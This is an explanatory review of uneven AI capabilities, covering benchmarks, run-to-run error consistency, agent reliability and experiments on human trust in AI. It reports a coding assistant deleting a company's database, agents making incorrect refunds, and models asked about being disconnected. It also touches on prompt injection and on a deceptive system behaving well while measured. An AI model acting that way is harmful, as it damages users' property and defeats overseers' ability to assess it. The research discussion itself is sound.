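**Some context is hard to supply.** A model can work only with the information it receives. A software project is ideal because it consists of text that someone can copy into the model's input. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at her university. The colleague has to use several awkward websites and know which guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether to phone or email them. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and a system built to handle the work at one university might be of little use at another. A model without this knowledge could correctly follow a rule that no longer applies.

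**Some settings contain opponents.** A scientist who uses a model to analyse data has no reason to trick it. But a model that reads web pages or incoming emails can meet a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the text for the model to follow. Military systems face enemies with a strong incentive to find such weaknesses. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would perform against an adversary, and a model can likewise be dependable in a laboratory but unsafe on the open internet.

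Robots still fail at most household tasks, and Toner argues that the boundary between mental and physical work is less clear than people assume. Automated laboratories can already mix powders and liquids and measure the results, but her husband's chemistry research involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and building others. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, so the advice counts as something a computer could give, even though it draws on decades of handling equipment.

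Mineault and colleagues give an explanation close to the first two. They argue that progress concentrates where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. To fix this, they propose collecting new data on how people think, including eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain recordings, with about 500 hours of brain recordings as a first milestone. They say the whole idea still needs testing.

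### How quickly measured gaps have closed

Particular weaknesses in AI models have tended to disappear. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of these environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and it treats this as the figure to compare with earlier scores. With another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working information, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

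Only a month before the September result, Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC-AGI tests as evidence that models struggle in novel situations where people quickly work out what to do. Other lists of failures have become outdated almost as fast. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics problems that need novel insight. By September, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. Toner's examples of baffling incompetence, such as failing to count how many times two lines crossed, came from models that are now several generations old.

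The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% suggests that some gaps in skill are due to the software around a model. Prunty and colleagues similarly note that they tested models in isolation, and that a program that kept track of everything out of view would in effect give a model object permanence.

Users can also work around a gap in a model's skills without closing it. Coey imagines a job as a chain of steps that must all succeed, with each step going to whoever does it better. Suppose a person succeeds at each of three steps 90% of the time, and a model succeeds 99%, 99% and 30% of the time. The person alone completes the job 73% of the time and the model alone 29%. If the person takes only the third step, the job is completed 88% of the time. Coey expects companies to redesign jobs so that they can be divided this way. On this view, a model doesn't need to be equally good at everything, as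 long as people can separate its strengths from its weaknesses.

The most ambitious argument, which Toner describes, is that once AI systems can do AI research, they will fix their own weaknesses. Programming and running experiments are among the skills improving fastest, and Morris and colleagues cite evidence that engineering work is a major bottleneck in AI research. A system with those strengths could look for its own failures, write new tests and training data, retrain and repeat the process, without waiting for people to notice each weakness. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its relative weaknesses.

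Coey adds that focusing on a model's worst remaining failure is a poor way to predict capability. By the time a model matched people at its weakest skill, it would be far ahead of them at most others, so anyone waiting for the last silly mistake to disappear would recognise powerful AI very late.

### Deployment before repair

ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a weakness can disappear once there is a test for it. But the benchmark has none of the four features Toner expects to slow progress. A computer scores every attempt, the environment supplies the context, nobody is trying to deceive the model, and nothing physical happens. The result is strong evidence against claims that models cannot learn to handle unfamiliar rules, but weak evidence about jobs in which nobody knows for years whether the work was good.

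Automated research faces the same obstacle. A research system can improve an ability quickly if it can measure which version is better. But if only an accident that must never happen would reveal a weakness, the system gets no more feedback than human researchers do. It may also share the weakness it is testing for, as KataGo's opponent did in self-play. Automated research would probably close measurable gaps faster than human researchers do, so unmeasured gaps would make up a larger share of those that remain.

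Models can also improve greatly on average while their pattern of failure stays much the same. Mineault and colleagues analysed results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The task length at which the best models succeed half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Throughout, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of the length at which they succeed half the time. This ratio would be about a third if models had the same chance of failing at every moment. For people it is about a twenty-fifth, because their chance of success falls much more slowly as tasks get longer.

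The researchers' fitted curves suggest that on a task ten times as long as one they complete 80% of the time, people would still succeed about 60% of the time and models about 34%. A worker with a constant risk of failing would succeed 11% of the time. Mineault and colleagues infer that models have improved by making fewer errors per step, without becoming much better at recovering from them. The curve for people rests on only two points, so the size of the difference between people and models is uncertain. The models' drop from 80% to about 34%, though, has barely changed since GPT-4.

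Even a gap in skill that closes quickly can do harm. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in about five months. If a model handles a million cases a day, and a gap causes a serious error in one case in ten million, the model will make about 15 serious errors in five months, any of which could be permanent. People also ask more of models as they improve. A company that trusted last year's model to draft emails may let this year's sign contracts, where a weakness that did no harm in emails can be expensive.

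Coey's division of labour depends on knowing where the model is weak. People judge this badly, and benchmarks help only with the abilities they cover. In his chain of three steps, operators who did not know about the weak one would see the model succeed 99% of the time at the two steps they had tested. Given the whole job, it would fail 71% of the time. They would soon notice a failure rate that high, but if the third step came up only once in 100,000 jobs, they might use the model for years before that happened.

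## Repeated-run tests of consistency and self-knowledge

Benchmarks usually give a model each question once, so they can't show whether a wrong answer is an occasional slip or an error the model makes every time. A hospital could catch many slips by asking the model again, but this wouldn't catch an error the model always makes. Researchers can tell the two apart by running the same model on the same task many times. If they also ask the model how confident it is, they can find out whether it reports lower confidence when it is wrong.

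### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how extremely capable AI models will fail. Such models might systematically pursue goals that nobody intended, or they might be a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal. The paper compares the second kind of failure to industrial accidents.

To measure which kind a model is prone to, they use a standard split from statistics. Suppose the right answer to a question is a number, and a model answers it many times. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. Together they account for the whole squared error:

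$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Incoherence is therefore the share of the error that comes from variation between runs. The table shows three models answering a question whose right answer is 0.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2 at random | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
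| 1 or 3 at random | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but averaging many answers removes the error only for the one that varies between 2 and −2. The other always answers 2, so its average is also 2.

Hägele and colleagues estimated bias and variance by running the same trained model repeatedly, rather than by the usual method of training a model repeatedly on different data. They varied the random sampling of the model's output and, on multiple-choice questions, also the worked examples in its prompt. Their measure therefore describes how one trained model behaves from run to run, which is what its users experience.

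### Longer reasoning and more scattered failures

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. These are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The work dates from summer 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and repairs to real software, checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked models about their attitudes, such as whether they object to being disconnected. They normally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

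They then sorted the questions by how much a model wrote, or how many actions it took, before finishing. For every leading model and every kind of task, incoherence was higher on the questions that took longer. On software repairs, o3-mini's errors were the most consistent on short tasks but became inconsistent fastest as tasks grew longer, while o4-mini's were less consistent on short tasks and changed less.

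Models often reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split each model's answers to the same question at the median length. The longer half was much less consistent but about equally accurate.

The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A short argument may make only one or two of a question's answer options look plausible, while a long one could do so for any of them. If so, the result comes from the questions and would appear with any model. The correlation would still help predict errors, but it would not show that thinking longer makes a model less consistent.

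The correlation is informative in any case, because errors need not become more scattered as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with variance 1 and a steady drift of 0.1 in one direction. After n steps the variance is n and the squared bias is 0.01n², so

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{n}{n + 0.01n^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01n}$$

The random share of the error is 0.99 after one step, 0.5 after 100 and about 0.01 after 10,000. Random errors partly cancel out while the drift keeps adding up, so systems that leaned steadily towards a wrong outcome would look more consistent on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that the systems they tested looked less consistent instead. The analogy is loose for multiple-choice questions, but the result is some evidence against a steady drift at the lengths they tested.

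In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between the two possible answers in almost every run. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. But answers like these don't show a settled wish to stay switched on.

### Model size and the direction of improvement

Larger models make fewer mistakes, and the researchers tested which kind of mistake disappears faster. They compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models' remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest group, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest group noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar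 rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, while Meta's Llama 3 did not.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own, each starting where the last one ended. As the networks grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same is true of powerful AI, training would remove wrong goals sooner than honest mistakes.

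RobertM (2026) objects to that reading in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked the skill to reach it, not because they were aiming for a different point. Their bias was a form of incompetence, so its decline doesn't show how quickly a network acquires the right goal. The objection seems right insofar as the experiment included no wrong goal for the networks to learn.

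RobertM also thinks the paper's abstract emphasizes the results on size selectively. In most of the experiments with language models, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. On one test, Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of length their most robust finding.

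### Averaging, and where it stops working

To test how much averaging helps, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers cut the variance by a factor of E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. For example, if a model had a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.6, averaging 32 answers would reduce its error from 0.8 to about 0.22 and its incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.09. Nearly all the remaining error would be bias, which averaging more answers can't reduce.

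Letting models reason for longer also made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect the extra time lets a model notice and correct its mistakes. But the effect was much smaller than the natural difference in consistency between a model's short and long answers to the same question.

Averaging requires many attempts from the same starting point. A program can read the same X-ray 32 times before a doctor acts on the result. But an agent that edits a live database changes it on the first attempt, so the next attempt starts from a different state. Hägele and colleagues consider averaging impractical for such work because people usually can't reset the world. Averaging also fails when a single action is irreversible, because the action takes effect before there are other attempts to average it with.

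Operators can sometimes get around this by asking for 32 plans and choosing among them before anyone acts. That works for a single large decision, such as whether to shut down a reactor. It is much harder in a long job where each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the researchers found errors most scattered in long jobs.

Scattered and consistent errors also require different precautions. If a model always fails in a certain situation, a tester who tries that situation once will see the error. But a backup copy of the model will make the same error, so the backup needs to be a different kind of model. An error that happens once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts, so finding it takes extensive testing, although a second run of the model would almost certainly not repeat it.

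### What "incoherence" suggests

RobertM's main complaint is that the paper uses "incoherent" in a technical sense but draws conclusions that depend on its everyday meaning. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused and unlikely to carry out a plan. In the paper, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it can be high in a system that hardly ever fails. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It is extremely accurate, but almost perfectly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance. By this measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

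Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 4 to 0.5 and variance falls from 4 to 1, incoherence rises from 50% to about 67%.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| After | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

The improved model is more accurate and more consistent, with a quarter of its earlier variance. Its incoherence has risen only because its bias has fallen proportionally more than its variance.

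In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher accepted that the team had not studied how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one run are related, and had sometimes overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. In its abstract, the team still predicts that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

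In the same discussion, the team defended the claim that the split matters. Developers work hard to reduce a model's total error but put little pressure on its composition, so measuring how that composition changes may help predict how stronger systems will fail. A model whose errors vary from run to run is also less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal across copies and over time. RobertM answered that a deceptive system would behave well during the measurements, and that its few errors could look harmlessly random.

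It is also difficult to use the measure to separate honest failures from pursuit of the wrong goal. KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups is an honest mistake, but it is consistent enough for an attacker to exploit repeatedly, so it would count as bias. A system with a harmful goal could vary a lot, because unpredictability is sometimes the best strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would score as highly inconsistent if the target were any one move. High incoherence is still evidence against a stable wrong goal, but low incoherence doesn't show that a system has one.

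### The 2023 survey behind the idea

The phrase "hot mess" comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), later one of the paper's researchers, who proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and the remaining six by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

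This is weak evidence about AI. There were few raters, and they disagreed widely about coherence, although they largely agreed about intelligence. Their instructions partly defined coherence as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. A thermostat does well by that standard because it does only one thing. Raters may therefore have been judging how simple each entity is, rather than the run-to-run consistency that Hägele and colleagues measure.

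Critics in 2023 also objected that coherence was the wrong thing to worry about. One reader argued that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is coherent, and that its influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that the reassuring conclusion seemed to assume that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. Human history contradicts this assumption, since people are inconsistent and frequently undermine their own plans but have still driven many other species extinct.

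The objection applies even more directly to honest failure. A power-grid controller that makes one bad decision in a million can cause a blackout without any coherent plan to do so, and the lack of a plan does not reduce the harm to the people who lose power.

### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

Hägele and colleagues study what makes up a model's errors. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs to know whether it will behave consistently from day to day, and how much harm it will do if it doesn't. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

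| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining them |
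| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Frequency and severity of rule violations |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where an agent can issue refunds or change bookings. Of its original 50 tasks, 24 had errors, so the researchers used only the 26 that others had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times.

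Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They usually chose similar types of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and their resource use varied widely. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they had more ways to approach a task.

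An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. A person who can check the results and try again gets something close to the higher figure, while a company that runs the agent unattended is exposed to the lower one. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs on its own.

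The flat overall score slightly overstates the problem. Most models already handled faulty tools and altered data formats well, so those measures had little room to improve. The score also penalises an agent for reaching the right answer by a different route, which matters for auditing but harms few customers. Consistency of outcomes, the part closest to honest failure, makes up only a ninth of the total.

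The two groups of researchers also use repeated runs differently. Suppose an agent passes a test with probability p. Rabanser and colleagues score its outcome consistency as (2p − 1)². Under the method that Hägele and colleagues use for software tests, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of that total, is p.

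| Chance of passing | Error | Outcome consistency | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When an agent's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, its outcomes become more consistent but its errors become more incoherent. These results are compatible because the agent behaves more predictably overall, and the few failures that remain are almost all slips that it would not repeat. Neither measure is much use without the success rate, since an agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency.

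The safety results were better. The most capable recent models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common. Another language model judged the violations, so these results are somewhat uncertain.

Even so, the safety score is a weak measure of catastrophic risk. It is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters. They cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An agent that committed no violations in five runs of 26 tasks, or 130 runs in total, could still have a violation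 rate of about 2%.

### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

An honest failure does less harm if the agent signals that it might be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than about its failures.

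An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, and the reverse. If it succeeds on 98% of tasks and always reports 98% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures. Suppose it handles 1,000 jobs and fails at 20. A supervisor with time to check 100 jobs would find about two of the failures, the same as by checking at random. If the agent had perfect discrimination, the supervisor could find all 20 by checking the jobs the agent was least confident about.

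Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Users of those models can therefore better estimate how often the agent will be wrong, but they can't predict much better which tasks it will get wrong.

The combined predictability score partly hides this. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 98% confidence would score about 0.98. An agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks and always reported 80% confidence would score 0.84. Neither agent's confidence distinguishes its failures from its successes, so an agent can raise its score by succeeding more often without getting better at predicting when it will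 fail.

Benchmark errors also distort these results. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, measured predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most.

Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to give a probability for each option on the science questions. A model that knows that it doesn't know the answer can assign 25% to each of four options every time, and its incoherence is then 0 because its error is the same on every run. But incoherence still rose on the questions that took longer, which means that the models' probabilities changed from run to run. A single statement of confidence on a hard question may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would claim if asked again.

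### Confidence on unfamiliar material

The most dangerous errors are confident ones in situations unlike an agent's training, and they may barely affect its average calibration. Suppose an agent always reports 95% confidence. It succeeds on 95% of familiar tasks, which make up 99% of its work, but on only 40% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is about 94.5%, so its confidence is only about half a percentage point too high overall, even though it is 55 points too high on unfamiliar tasks.

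GAIA offers some evidence on this because it divides its tasks into three levels of difficulty. Calibration and discrimination both got modestly worse on harder tasks, with large differences between models. However, the levels reflect how many steps and tools a task needs, and an agent can be familiar with every step of a long task. The results show that agents' confidence becomes less dependable as work gets more complicated, but they don't show how agents would behave on work that is new to them.

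The clearest case of confident error on unfamiliar material is still KataGo, which estimated a high chance of winning in games it was about to lose. Language models might do better, because they can express doubt in words and were trained on a great deal of text about the limits of knowledge, but these results don't show whether they do.

The timing of the warning matters as much as its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues collected each agent's confidence after it had finished, which is early enough if a person reviews the work before it takes effect. It is too late if the agent has already issued a refund, or deleted a company's database, as one coding assistant did. The mathematical results on asking for help require a system to recognise an unfamiliar situation before it acts. An agent that can tell afterwards that it probably failed may still be unable to predict the failure, because the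 evidence may appear only once the work is under way.

### Tasks without a known answer

Researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary without knowing the right answer, but they need it to measure bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one. Hägele and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice answer keys, software tests and a mathematical function with a known minimum. When they removed the answer options from the questions about a model's attitudes, they could measure only how much the meaning of its answers varied. That variation generally increased with the length of the reasoning.

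In real work, this means that repeated runs can warn that a model's answers are unreliable but cannot confirm that they are right. If 30 runs of a model give 30 different designs for a bridge, the engineer has good reason to distrust all of them. If all 30 runs give the same design, it may be right, or the model may have the same gap in its knowledge on every run.

Agreement between runs is least informative for the newest, highest-stakes work. If operators ran the imagined AI designer of plastic-digesting microbes 30 times, every run could recommend the same organism and overlook the same ecological effect, and nobody could check the recommendation against a known answer until someone released the microbe.

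## Experiments on how people decide when to trust an AI

A confident error does little harm until somebody acts on it. Whether people act on it depends on how well they can tell which tasks the system will get wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people realistic work, with and without an AI, and comparing the results.

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The best-known experiment of this kind is the source of the phrase "jagged technological frontier". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which helped design the tasks and collected the data. About half worked through 18 tasks in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. The others advised an invented company on which of its brands had the most room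 to grow. Within each half, consultants were randomly assigned to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts for it.

When the researchers tried both sets of tasks on GPT-4 beforehand, it did the shoe tasks well from simple instructions. They designed the brand task so that a consultant who simply gave everything to GPT-4 would get a wrong recommendation. The task's spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews with company staff included details that changed the answer.

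| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the brand task, consultants in the two groups with GPT-4 gave wrong recommendations about 35% of the time on average. Their error rate was 19 percentage points higher than that of consultants without the model, and more than twice as high.

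All the consultants on the brand task had the spreadsheet and the interviews, so they could have ignored GPT-4. But they had no sign that it would fail at this task. The work was familiar, and each consultant did only one half of the experiment, so none of them saw the model succeed at one kind of task and fail at the other.

Graders who did not know the right answer found recommendations written with GPT-4 more persuasive, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Wrong recommendations written with the model scored an estimated 7 or so out of 10, while correct ones written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged only the quality of the argument would have tended to prefer the wrong advice.

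### How far the result carries

The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and a current model might well solve the brand task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic tests of AI trail behind the newest models, points out that using an old model does not by itself make a finding wrong. Somebody has to rerun the test to find out. The size of the fall also depends on the task. The researchers picked one that GPT-4 would get wrong, and they acknowledge that using only one is a limitation. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when consultants meet such a task, but not how often they do.

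To check the gains on the shoe tasks, the researchers had design specialists regrade the answers, and the gains came out larger. Other experiments also found that AI help can make people perform worse, though they used different tasks and so bear only indirectly on the 19-point fall. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite one by Choi and Schwarcz on law examinations, in which the weakest students gained a great deal and stronger ones did worse. In another, by Otis and colleagues, strong small-business owners in Kenya benefited from AI advice, while weak ones tended to do worse after following it.

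It is unclear who benefits most from using AI. On the shoe tasks, below-average consultants improved by 43% and above-average ones by 17%. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a large online experiment by Haslberger and colleagues in which ChatGPT did not narrow the gaps between educational or occupational groups, and widened the gap between younger and older workers. An organisation can't assume that its best or weakest people will be the ones who notice a bad answer.

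### What people infer from one answer

People often judge a system by trying it on something and guessing what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. Let b(x) be a person's estimate of the chance that a model will answer question x correctly. The function describes how this estimate changes to b(x | x′) after the person sees another question, x′, and the model's answer to it.

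Such guesses work fairly well when they are about people. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do long division. The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people apply this reasoning to language models. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 sets of benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

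In most randomly chosen pairs, the second question did not change the estimate. People learn little about a model's arithmetic from knowing that it can answer a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, then showed participants more pairs of that kind. They collected 18,972 examples.

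People's guesses followed patterns. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model's previous answer was right did so 60% of the time.

The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of people's guesses and compared them with the answers of eight language models. Some of the guesses about Llama-2 70B, one of the larger models, were wrong. After it correctly kept track of football players as they swapped positions, people became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question, but it got that question wrong. It could also say what the philosopher Hume thought morality rests on, but it failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong.

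### Why a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues show with an example that a more capable model can produce worse results. Suppose a user has equal numbers of questions on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. The user notices this, gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable. After seeing it solve a hard problem, the user gives it all the questions, and a third of its answers are wrong.

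Model B can answer every question that model A can, and more. Which one serves the user better depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −α. For every three questions, one of each type, model A scores 1 and model B scores 2 − α. Model B is the better choice if α is below 1. If α is 19, model B scores −17.

The same costs determine how accurate a system must be before it is worth using. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the average gain per use is

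$$p - \alpha(1-p), \quad\text{which is positive only if}\quad p > \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

When α is 19, trusting the system gives an expected gain only if it is right more than 95% of the time. Slightly overestimating its accuracy can therefore lead someone to trust it at an expected loss.

| Accuracy | Average gain if a wrong answer loses 1 | Average gain if a wrong answer loses 19 |
|---|---|---|
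| 99% | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| 97% | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 93% | 0.86 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 0.80 | −1 |

Suppose a user gains 1 point when an AI system's answer is right and loses 19 when it is wrong. A user who believes the system is 97% accurate when it is really 93% accurate expects to gain 0.4 points per use but loses 0.4 on average. If the user lost only 1 point for a wrong answer, the same misjudgement would hardly matter. A short trial is unlikely to reveal the error, because a 93% accurate system has a 23% chance of getting its first 20 answers all right.

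Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's estimates matched each model's answers, using the same weight α for mistakes:

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and b is the person's estimate after seeing one earlier answer. People score well if they are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. Each row of the table uses a different threshold, α/(1 + α), the accuracy a user would require before relying on the model.

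| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered least and worst when they mattered most. But the reversal is small. At the 95% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.384 and 0.393, and the estimates come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's large advantage disappears as mistakes matter more.

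At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 therefore means that people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The score was about the same for every model. GPT-4 got more questions right, but people were no better at predicting its failures.

The study measured beliefs, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. They also saw only one answer before revising their estimates, while regular users see many. Vafa and colleagues expect people's guesses to change as they get to know the technology, and suggest repeating the survey over time.

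### Why good average quality is not enough

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies the same problem mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The AI in his model makes only honest mistakes, since it always gives the best estimate its knowledge allows. Users are harmed because they can't tell where its knowledge is limited.

Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer drifts at random from one point to the next, so neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers. The AI knows the right answer only at scattered points, λ of them per unit of length on average, and it estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known point to the next. For a task x between known points at a and b, the expected squared error is

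$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 2 it reaches 0.5, and in a gap of length 8 it reaches 2. A user who relies on the AI gains 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the error at point x and q is how much error the user can tolerate. A user who does the task some other way gains 0.

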